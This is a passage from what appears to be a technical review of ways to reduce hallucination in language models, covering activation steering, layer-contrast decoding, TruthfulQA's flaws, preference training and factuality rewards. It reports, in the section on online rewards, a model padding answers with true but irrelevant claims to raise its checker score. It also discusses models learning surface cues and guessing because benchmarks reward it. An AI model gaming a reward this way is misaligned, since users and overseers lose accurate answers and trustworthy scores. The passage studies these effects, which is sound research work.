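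The training data is also a problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. A classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length, separates the two with an AUC of 0.973. A method trained on this data can therefore learn to prefer short answers rather than true ones. This may be why the share of informative answers fell by 12 points with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. LoRA's poor result is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning on better data. ITI would have the same problem if its directions came from these examples, as the first control implies.

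Sun's result for DoLa is more believable because Da Silva and colleagues found something similar, with no gain on the base version of Llama 3 8B. *PruneCD* reported a large gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it came from fewer refusals. Without DoLa, only 42% of that model's answers were informative, compared with 69% in Sun's test, so DoLa had more refusals to remove.

### How the test changes the result

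Overlap between training and test questions can inflate a score, because a trained method can memorize the answers. When Sun trained TRACE-LD on data that overlapped with 27% of TruthfulQA, its score rose by 7.5 points. Training on HaluEval QA raised it by only 1 point. But a second experiment, which varied the overlap, gave the opposite picture:

| Training data | Overlap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
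| HaluEval QA | 0% | +1.5 |
| Similar questions to TruthfulQA's | 0% | +1.0 |
| 40 TruthfulQA examples | 5% | 0 |
| 220 TruthfulQA examples | 27% | −1.5 |

One run gained 7.5 points and the other lost 1.5 at about the same overlap, and Sun doesn't explain the difference. The scores behind this table differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With that many questions, a 9-point gap is about two standard errors, so chance might just explain it. A different adapter or a different set of questions might also explain it. Sun takes both the rise and the fall as signs of contamination, but memorized answers should raise a score. The paper's claim that contamination inflates gains sixfold therefore has little support.

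This kind of contamination doesn't explain the original results either, because DoLa involves no training on the answers, and Li and colleagues tested ITI on questions held out from its training data.

The choice of judge made a much larger difference. With its default prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored greedy decoding at 59% and TRACE-LD at 60%. When the prompt spelled out a marking scheme, the scores were 83% and 80%. Qwen-235B gave them 70% and 49%. Sun says that rewording the prompt shifts scores by 7 points, but the score for greedy decoding shifted by 24. Without human ratings, we can't tell which judge's scores are right.

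One remedy is to give the judge a correct answer to compare with. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using maths problems whose answers software can check. They measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. Ordinary multiple-choice scores reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

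Simple baselines are an easy safeguard against overrating small gains. Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 0.3 gained 2 points on 100 questions, more than any trained adapter. On the full benchmark, that gain shrank to 1 point (61 wins and 53 losses), which could easily be chance. TRACE-LD's gain of 1 point on the 100 questions became a loss of 2 on the full benchmark. A published improvement of 1 or 2 points on TruthfulQA may therefore be no better than the gain from an arbitrary change of temperature.

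TRACE-LD's 1-point gain fell to 0.5 points on answers of similar length and became a 2.2-point loss on answers that were not refusals. These differences are within the noise, but they show how a change in answer length or refusal rate could produce an apparent gain in accuracy.

### Reasoning before answering

Self-critique and chain-of-thought prompting did better than any change to activations or logits. Sun compared them with TRACE-LD on two models (scores in percent):

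| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Greedy decoding | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| | TRACE-LD | 59.1 | 30.8 | 74.2 |
| | Self-critique | 64.1 | 37.0 | 75.3 |
| | Chain of thought | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Greedy decoding | 76.1 | 39.0 | 62.8 |
| | TRACE-LD | 80.0 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| | Self-critique | 82.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
| | Chain of thought | 75.5 | 68.5 | 78.8 |

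Llama's 12-point gain from chain of thought on TruthfulQA is the least certain. Its chain-of-thought score of 73.0% matches the score from the run on 200 questions, but the baseline beside it in the table covers all 817. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on 200 questions and 3.1 on the full set, which is about 25 questions in both cases. If the 200 questions were part of the 817 and the answers stayed the same, self-critique produced no net gain on the other 617. The smaller sample may have been unusually favourable, in which case the gain from chain of thought would also shrink on the full set. On Qwen, chain of thought didn't improve TruthfulQA at all.

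The gains of 5.6 and 16 points on 500 TriviaQA questions are better evidence. They also fit the earlier finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts.

The benefit doesn't come from longer answers. When Sun asked Llama to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75% on TruthfulQA with answers averaging 245 characters, less than half their ordinary length. Explicit criticism also seems unnecessary, because asking the model only to rewrite its answer worked equally well.

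### When caution looks like accuracy

A method can raise the share of true answers by making the model's answers less informative. In Sun's test of two-model contrast, raising the weight of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the share of true answers from 84% to 93%, but cut the share of informative answers from 76% to 42%. The share that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

These three percentages determine the share of answers in each of the four possible combinations. The table shows these shares for Sun's results and for those that *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported for Llama-2-7B-chat on the same benchmark. All figures are percentages of answers.

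| Test | True, informative | True, uninformative | False, informative | False, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun: greedy | 59 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| Sun: weakest contrast | 66 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Sun: strongest contrast | 40 | 53 | 2 | 5 |
| Chen: unmodified | 55.8 | 7.1 | 37.0 | 0.1 |
| Chen: ITI | 52.5 | 14.0 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| Chen: DoLa | 58.5 | 2.6 | 38.6 | 0.3 |

At the strongest contrast, the model gave 8 fewer informative false answers per 100 questions than at the weakest, but also 26 fewer useful true answers. The share of true answers alone would make this look like an improvement.

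In Chen and colleagues' results, ITI has the highest share of true answers and DoLa the lowest, but their positions reverse when answers must be both true and informative. ITI raised the refusal rate from 12.7% to 21.6%, while DoLa lowered it to 7.2%.

ITI made the model withhold more answers, and its selection was slightly better than random. It removed 3.3 points of true, informative answers and 3.6 points of false, informative ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 4.2 and 2.8 points. A user who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one might accept this tradeoff, but should first compare ITI with a prompt that asks the model to be careful.

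The first row of the table also casts doubt on Sun's judge. TruthfulQA counts an answer that asserts nothing as true, so very few answers should be both false and uninformative. Almost none of Chen and colleagues' answers are, but 24% of Sun's greedy answers are. The judge may have marked some refusals as false. The weakest contrast's score of 66% is also puzzling, because it beats both greedy decoding and the temperature change, although Sun concluded that no such method did. The sweep may have used different questions or a different judging prompt.

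### What TruthfulQA measures

The form of a TruthfulQA answer also often reveals whether it is true. After TurnTrout showed in January 2025 that simple test-taking tricks work on the multiple-choice version, the benchmark's creators released a revision, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. The revision pairs each true answer with one false answer and, where possible, matches the two in length and format. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old. The creators infer that models had not been relying much on clues from the extra options, and that past results are probably valid.

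The revision still leaves cues to the true answer. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the paired answers without the questions, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time on held-out pairs. Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% using only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation is the strongest cue. According to the project page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The difference is partly inherent in the subject, since "no" is often the right reply to a question based on a myth.

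These cues matter for ITI because its directions come from TruthfulQA's reference answers. A direction that partly encodes "begin with a denial" would raise the score on held-out TruthfulQA questions but do little for accuracy on other facts. Namjoo and colleagues observed this kind of learning in classifiers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the revised pairs, then tested it on new questions whose false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. It was right only 26.7% of the time, far below chance.

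They also made a cleaned version by removing the pairs that most reinforce the cues, which left 476 of the 790. The six features do barely better than chance on it, with an AUC of 0.528. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the Llama classifier's accuracy from 26.7% to 45.0%. The ranking of 14 models changed little, which suggests that the cues distort training on TruthfulQA more than comparisons between models. Computing ITI's directions from the cleaned pairs would show how much of its gain depends on such cues.

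TruthfulQA questions also appear in training data. The preference dataset from *UltraFeedback* (2023) includes 811 of them, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). *UltraFeedback* reports removing overlaps with a few other test sets and advises users to check the rest. The TruthfulQA overlap seems to have had little effect. Training on those 811 questions alone changed a model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on the full dataset of about 61,000 examples raised it to 69.3. *SmolTulu* (2024) found an overlap of only 0.61% with TruthfulQA in a later preference dataset. Still, a model may owe part of its score to having seen the questions, so researchers who compare steering with fine-tuning need to check for overlap.

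Even without these flaws, the benchmark is narrow, since many hallucinations concern obscure people, dates and events about which no popular myth exists. The TruthfulQA paper says that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truthfulness. It adds that scores depend on both a model's background knowledge and its tendency to tell the truth, so a more capable model can score higher without being more inclined to tell the truth.

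### Obscure facts and long answers

Tests of steering and layer contrast on other kinds of factual writing are scarce. As late as July 2026, Sakai and colleagues left free-form answers to future work. *DHI* (2026) is an exception. It proposes contrasting a chat model with a copy trained to hallucinate, and compares this with earlier methods on FActScore's biographies, using Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Requests answered | Statements per answer | FActScore |
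|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| ITI | 41.9% | 40.8 | 62.4% |
| DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% |
| ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |
| DHI | 41.2% | 49.9 | 68.1% |

ITI and DoLa both scored slightly below greedy decoding, but each made the model answer a few more requests, and the extra ones may concern more obscure people. Multiplying the columns gives a rough count of statements per request, including requests the model declined. DoLa produced about 12 supported statements and 8 unsupported ones, compared with about 11 and 6 for greedy decoding, so more than half of the added statements were unsupported.

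Length is another confound. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that long answers become less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows. This could explain part of DoLa's lower score but not ITI's, since ITI's answers were shorter than the ordinary ones. The methods that contrast with a model trained to hallucinate improved the score, but the evidence for DHI's gain comes from the paper that proposed it.

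SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is better for distinguishing caution from accuracy because its graders count wrong answers separately from questions the model did not attempt. *Fusion Steering* (2025) reports that steering raised the share of correct answers on 260 SimpleQA questions from 3.5% to 25.4%. However, this method uses a different vector for each prompt, and that vector can contain information about the answer. The gain is therefore not evidence that a single truthfulness direction, computed in advance, would help with obscure facts.

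## Training a model to be factual: RLHF, preference optimization and factuality rewards

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it needs no added vector or second set of predictions when the model answers. Its effect on hallucination depends on what the training rewards. The usual reward is human approval, and people sometimes approve of false answers.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

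Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts $x$ paired with good answers $y$. It minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the answer. This is the objective of pretraining applied to a small set of chosen answers. SFT makes those answers more likely, but it includes no examples of what to avoid.

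Comparisons between answers supply such examples. To explain why these matter, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold but should not repeat it in half of its answers, a case close to TruthfulQA.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from comparisons in two stages. First, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, a person picks the better one, and a *reward model* $r$ learns to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted choice:

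$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. A difference of 1 means people should choose $y_w$ 73% of the time.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

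Suppose the SFT model names Seattle as Washington's capital 60% of the time and Olympia 40%, and $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward is 1 for Olympia and 0 for Seattle, training raises Olympia to 83%. If raters prefer Seattle by the same margin, training raises Seattle to 92%, because the objective accounts for truth only to the extent that raters notice it.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the following loss, averaged over pairs of answers:

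$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each logarithm measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. Suppose $y_w$ is true, $y_l$ is false, $\beta = 0.1$, and the log ratios are +2 and −3. The true answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the false one about a twentieth as likely. The expression in brackets, the *margin*, is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

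Only the difference between the log ratios affects the loss. Log ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, although training would have made the true answer less likely.

### Why people may prefer a false answer

Raters often can't tell which answer is true. Checking every claim in one long answer costs about $4, according to an estimate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cite in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Without such a check, raters can end up choosing an answer for its style. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers.

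Raters also tend to reward detail, and each added detail could be wrong. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FLAME* using Llama-2 70B, with the model itself judging which answers were better. DPO made its answers to general instructions 64% longer. In biographies, it added about 12 statements per answer, of which 8 were false.

Another explanation concerns how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, first prove that a base model will generally make errors even if its training text contains none. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the share of the model's output that is wrong. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be its error rate as a classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, where it counts a statement as valid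 if it assigns it a high enough probability. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get roughly 20% or more wrong when it writes them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues infer that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

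A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, but also makes 36 false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight prominent benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

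Penalizing wrong answers would reduce the incentive to guess. If each wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% for $c = 3$. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring to discourage guessing, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the other benchmarks. TruthfulQA's truth score has the opposite fault, since it gives full marks for declining to answer.

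Models can still guess when the prompt tells them not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Their argument explains why a developer who selects models by benchmark scores would end up with models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in any real model comes from benchmarks rather than from raters' preferences.

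### The gains on common misconceptions

Ordinary post-training does raise truthfulness scores. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In the original ITI experiments, the instruction-tuned Vicuna scored 21 points higher on true\*informative than its base model, LLaMA-7B, before any steering. The 13-point gain described earlier, from training on the UltraFeedback preference data, is further evidence.

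These results are compatible with the arguments above. A rater can recognize a famous myth without looking anything up, and the model has probably read the refutation, so preference training can favor the correct answer. But a rater would have to look up a minor actor's birth year, and the model may not have read it. A better TruthfulQA score after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the model makes fewer errors about obscure facts.

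The gains on misconceptions aren't universal either. When Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with ordinary DPO, its MC1 on 500 TruthfulQA questions fell from 50.0% to 47.2%. SFT lowered it to 37.1%. Only the drop after SFT is larger than sampling error.

### Facts that are new to the model

Training a model on accurate text that contains facts it has not learned may teach it to make specific claims that its own knowledge does not support. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in 2024. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it.

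Lin, Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with biographies. They gave Llama-2 7B retrieved documents while it wrote biographies of 500 people, which made its text much more accurate. They then trained the model, without the documents, either on these biographies or on ones it had written unaided. The table gives the average number of right and wrong statements per biography for 183 other people.

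| Model | FActScore | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no documents | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own text | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better text over its own worse text | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, text written with documents over its own text | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

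The two SFT models differ little, but the two DPO models differ by 18 points. The worst model was trained to prefer accurate text to its own less accurate text, yet it made far more errors. Imitating the length of its training data can't explain this, because the model wrote about a third more statements than either source of that data. It's more likely that DPO taught it to write as if it had documents to consult.

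This result shaped later methods, which mostly train a model on its own answers and use outside evidence only to choose among them.

### FLAME: separate rewards for facts and helpfulness

Lin, Gao and colleagues built FLAME to apply this lesson to a general assistant. They started from Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human answers. The model sorted the instructions into those that call for facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. For SFT, they used the model's own answers to the factual instructions, so that training would not introduce unfamiliar facts, and human answers to the rest.

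DPO training used two sets of preference pairs. For the first, the model judged which of its own answers followed the instruction better. For the second, an automatic checker much like FActScore computed the share of correct claims in each of four answers. The answers with the highest and lowest shares formed a pair, unless one was much more helpful than the other.

The table gives results on biographies. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to general instructions over those of the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO.

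| Training | FActScore | Right | Wrong | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on facts only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

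Training only on factual pairs, an approach close to the earlier FactTune, made the model more accurate but less helpful. FLAME avoided this loss of helpfulness. Compared with ordinary training, it produced 6.5 fewer wrong statements and 1.3 more correct ones per biography, and it scored 6 and 7 points higher on two other sets of factual instructions.

FLAME still scored 5 points below the base model prompted with only five examples, so it reduced the damage from instruction tuning but did not undo it. However, it wrote far more correct statements than the base model. Part of the improvement came from writing less about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about a little-known actress, the ordinary model gave a long answer full of errors, while FLAME gave a short biography.

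The checker used in training resembles the final test, so the model may have learned what such checkers accept. The TruthfulQA results offer little independent confirmation, because Lin, Gao and colleagues scored them by word overlap with reference answers, and their two overlap measures often ranked the models differently.

### F-DPO: correcting the preference labels

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a simpler repair. Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. Where raters preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one, it swaps the two. It then changes the loss for every pair in which only the preferred answer is factual, by subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the difference $m$ between the log ratios:

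$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda)\big).$$

Other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. With $\lambda = 100$, the main setting, the worked example's margin falls from 0.5 to $0.1 \times (5 - 100) = -9.5$, and its loss rises from 0.47 to 9.5. Under ordinary DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks as its margin grows, but under F-DPO it stays at almost full strength until the log ratios differ by nearly 100.

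The training data consists of 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels. A language model wrote extra hallucinated answers by inserting errors into correct ones. GPT-4o-mini also scored the results from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5, which Chaduvula and colleagues count as hallucinations. The first three columns cover held-out examples from the same dataset, and the last two cover AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions.

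| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

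Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, which supports the claim that preference data can reward false answers. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for every model on the held-out examples, though Gemma-2-2B was still worse than before either kind of training.

On AlpacaEval the gains almost disappear, and Qwen3-8B gets worse. One reason is that most models had little room to improve there, and another may be that the held-out scores partly measure something other than factual accuracy. In two published examples, the judge gave an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it helped with an illegal or unethical request, and gave high marks to an answer that declined or redirected the request. However, human ratings of a sample correlated with the judge's scores at 0.8.

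Helpfulness scores rose for all seven models on the held-out examples. On AlpacaEval, most scores barely changed, though Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 7.3 to 7.6 and Qwen3-8B's fell from 8.2 to 8.0.

The TruthfulQA result is better evidence that the method generalizes, because it doesn't depend on the judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 from 50.0% to 58.5%. However, MC1 and MC3 are identical for every method in that test, which is very unlikely under the usual definitions, so the scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

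### Rewards that check each claim

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and each one is scored, so training can take account of new behaviors as they develop. It can also reinforce behaviors that raise the score without improving the answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues applied this approach to models that write out their reasoning first. Such reasoning may not help with long answers, although Sun found that it improved short trivia answers. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, an average of 44.7% of the claims by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. QwQ-32B also did worse than Qwen-2.5-32B, at 38.3% against 51.4%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at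 maths and code caused the lower accuracy.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 synthetic questions, 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them correct, was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}].$$

The first term is the share of correct claims, the second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the untrained model's. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and also discourages very short answers, since a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten correct claims out of ten score 0.91.

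For each question, the model wrote four answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. A checker called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and compared them with search results. Checking an answer originally took two minutes, but running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds. The checking alone still required 32 high-end GPUs.

The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

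| Training | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, accuracy and quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8% |
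| Online, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. Comparing each answer with the original model's answer prevented most of this padding. The main model was trained only for accuracy and quality, with the weight on detail set to zero.

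Online training gave almost the same accuracy as DPO and a much better win rate. The reward is a single score for the whole answer, so the model gets no separate feedback on any particular fact. Most of the gain probably comes from choosing claims the model can already support, which is also the aim of steering and layer contrast.

The answers may still contain some padding. On a set of especially hard questions, the share of correct claims rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and the number of correct claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have recalled that many relevant facts. The final test used the original VeriScore with different checking models from those used in training, which reduces the risk of fitting one checker's quirks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the results.

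### Confident errors after post-training

A model's probabilities can help users spot its errors if it assigns low probabilities to answers it is likely to get wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that post-training makes the probabilities less useful for this. It compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions and counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers.

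| Model | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: tuned | Share of confident answers wrong: base | Share of confident answers wrong: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning, partly because the tuned models gave many more confident answers overall, including correct ones. But each confident answer was also three to ten times as likely to be wrong.

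Different prompts account for part of the increase, but three tuned models given a bare question instead of a chat prompt still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. In a series of published checkpoints from one LLaMA-3.1-8B model, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

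The paper reports conflicting effects of post-training on accuracy. Its main results show Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6%, but its breakdown by dataset shows gains of about 10 points on one set of questions and 15 on the other. Confident errors rise sharply in both the main results and the breakdown, so the increase is more certain than its size.

The proposed cause is that DPO's loss always falls as the margin between the two answers grows, so training never stops pushing them apart. The formula does work this way, but that doesn't prove the top answer must approach certainty, since DPO can also widen the margin by making the rejected answer less likely. It also doesn't explain the rise after SFT, which doesn't use pairs.

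The paper's remedy stops widening the margin once it reaches a cap of at most 3.8, or less if the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the cap mainly prevents the harm from overtraining.

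With $\beta = 0.1$, the cap stops training on a pair by the time its log ratios differ by 38, while F-DPO pushes hard until they differ by almost 100. Chaduvula and colleagues did not measure confidence, so F-DPO might reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect.

High confidence also limits what layer contrast can change. If the top token has more than 91% of the probability, no other token can pass DoLa's cut-off, so DoLa has to keep it. The layer-contrast test in *The Alignment Paradox*, mentioned earlier for one layer of Mistral-7B, covered 24 settings. Each subtracted a fraction of one fixed layer's logits and had to preserve at least 97% of the 200 confident right answers. Of the eight settings with published results, the best that met this condition corrected 4 of the 200 confident errors and made no right answers wrong. Another setting made 198 of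 the 200 right answers wrong.

Layer contrast did slightly better in a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It eliminated 27 of 324 confident errors while preserving 97.1% of right answers, which was better than voting among several samples or discarding uncertain answers.

Post-training does not seem to erase the information that steering tries to use. After ten passes of DPO on Mistral-7B, a probe on layer 16 separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the base model. But detecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. When the tuned model made confident errors on common trivia, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in its predictions. On questions about more obscure subjects, the median was 42, too low for a modest change to the logits to bring the token to the top.

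## Steering, layer contrast and fine-tuning compared

Most studies test one approach at a time, each on its own models and questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared all three on the same tasks in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write more accurate biographies and medical answers, and ran ITI and DoLa on versions without that training. Fine-tuning did best in all four tests, and ITI also helped in three of them.

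### FactTune: preference pairs without human labels

FactTune applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by software. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores each one for accuracy, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one. The training prompts covered 296 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 common medical conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. Ten answers form 45 pairs and six form 15, so each task supplied a little over 13,000 pairs, minus ties.

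Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring an answer. In both, GPT-3.5 first splits the answer into atomic claims. FactTune-FS then computes the answer's FActScore by using a Llama model trained for fact-checking to compare the claims with Wikipedia.

FactTune-MC uses a model's confidence and no reference text:

1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Without the word "instrument", a model might divide its answers between the cello and basketball, and look uncertain when only the question was vague.
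2. LLaMA-7B answers the question 20 times.
3. A program groups answers with the same content words. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence score for the claim.

The answer's score is the average confidence of its claims. If the largest groups for three claims contain 18, 12 and 6 of the 20 answers, the confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answer scores 0.6.

As described, this procedure doesn't check whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. If a biography says Yo-Yo Ma was born in London and LLaMA-7B answers "Paris" 18 times out of 20, the false claim still scores 0.9. FactTune-MC may therefore work partly by teaching a model to keep to subjects it knows well.

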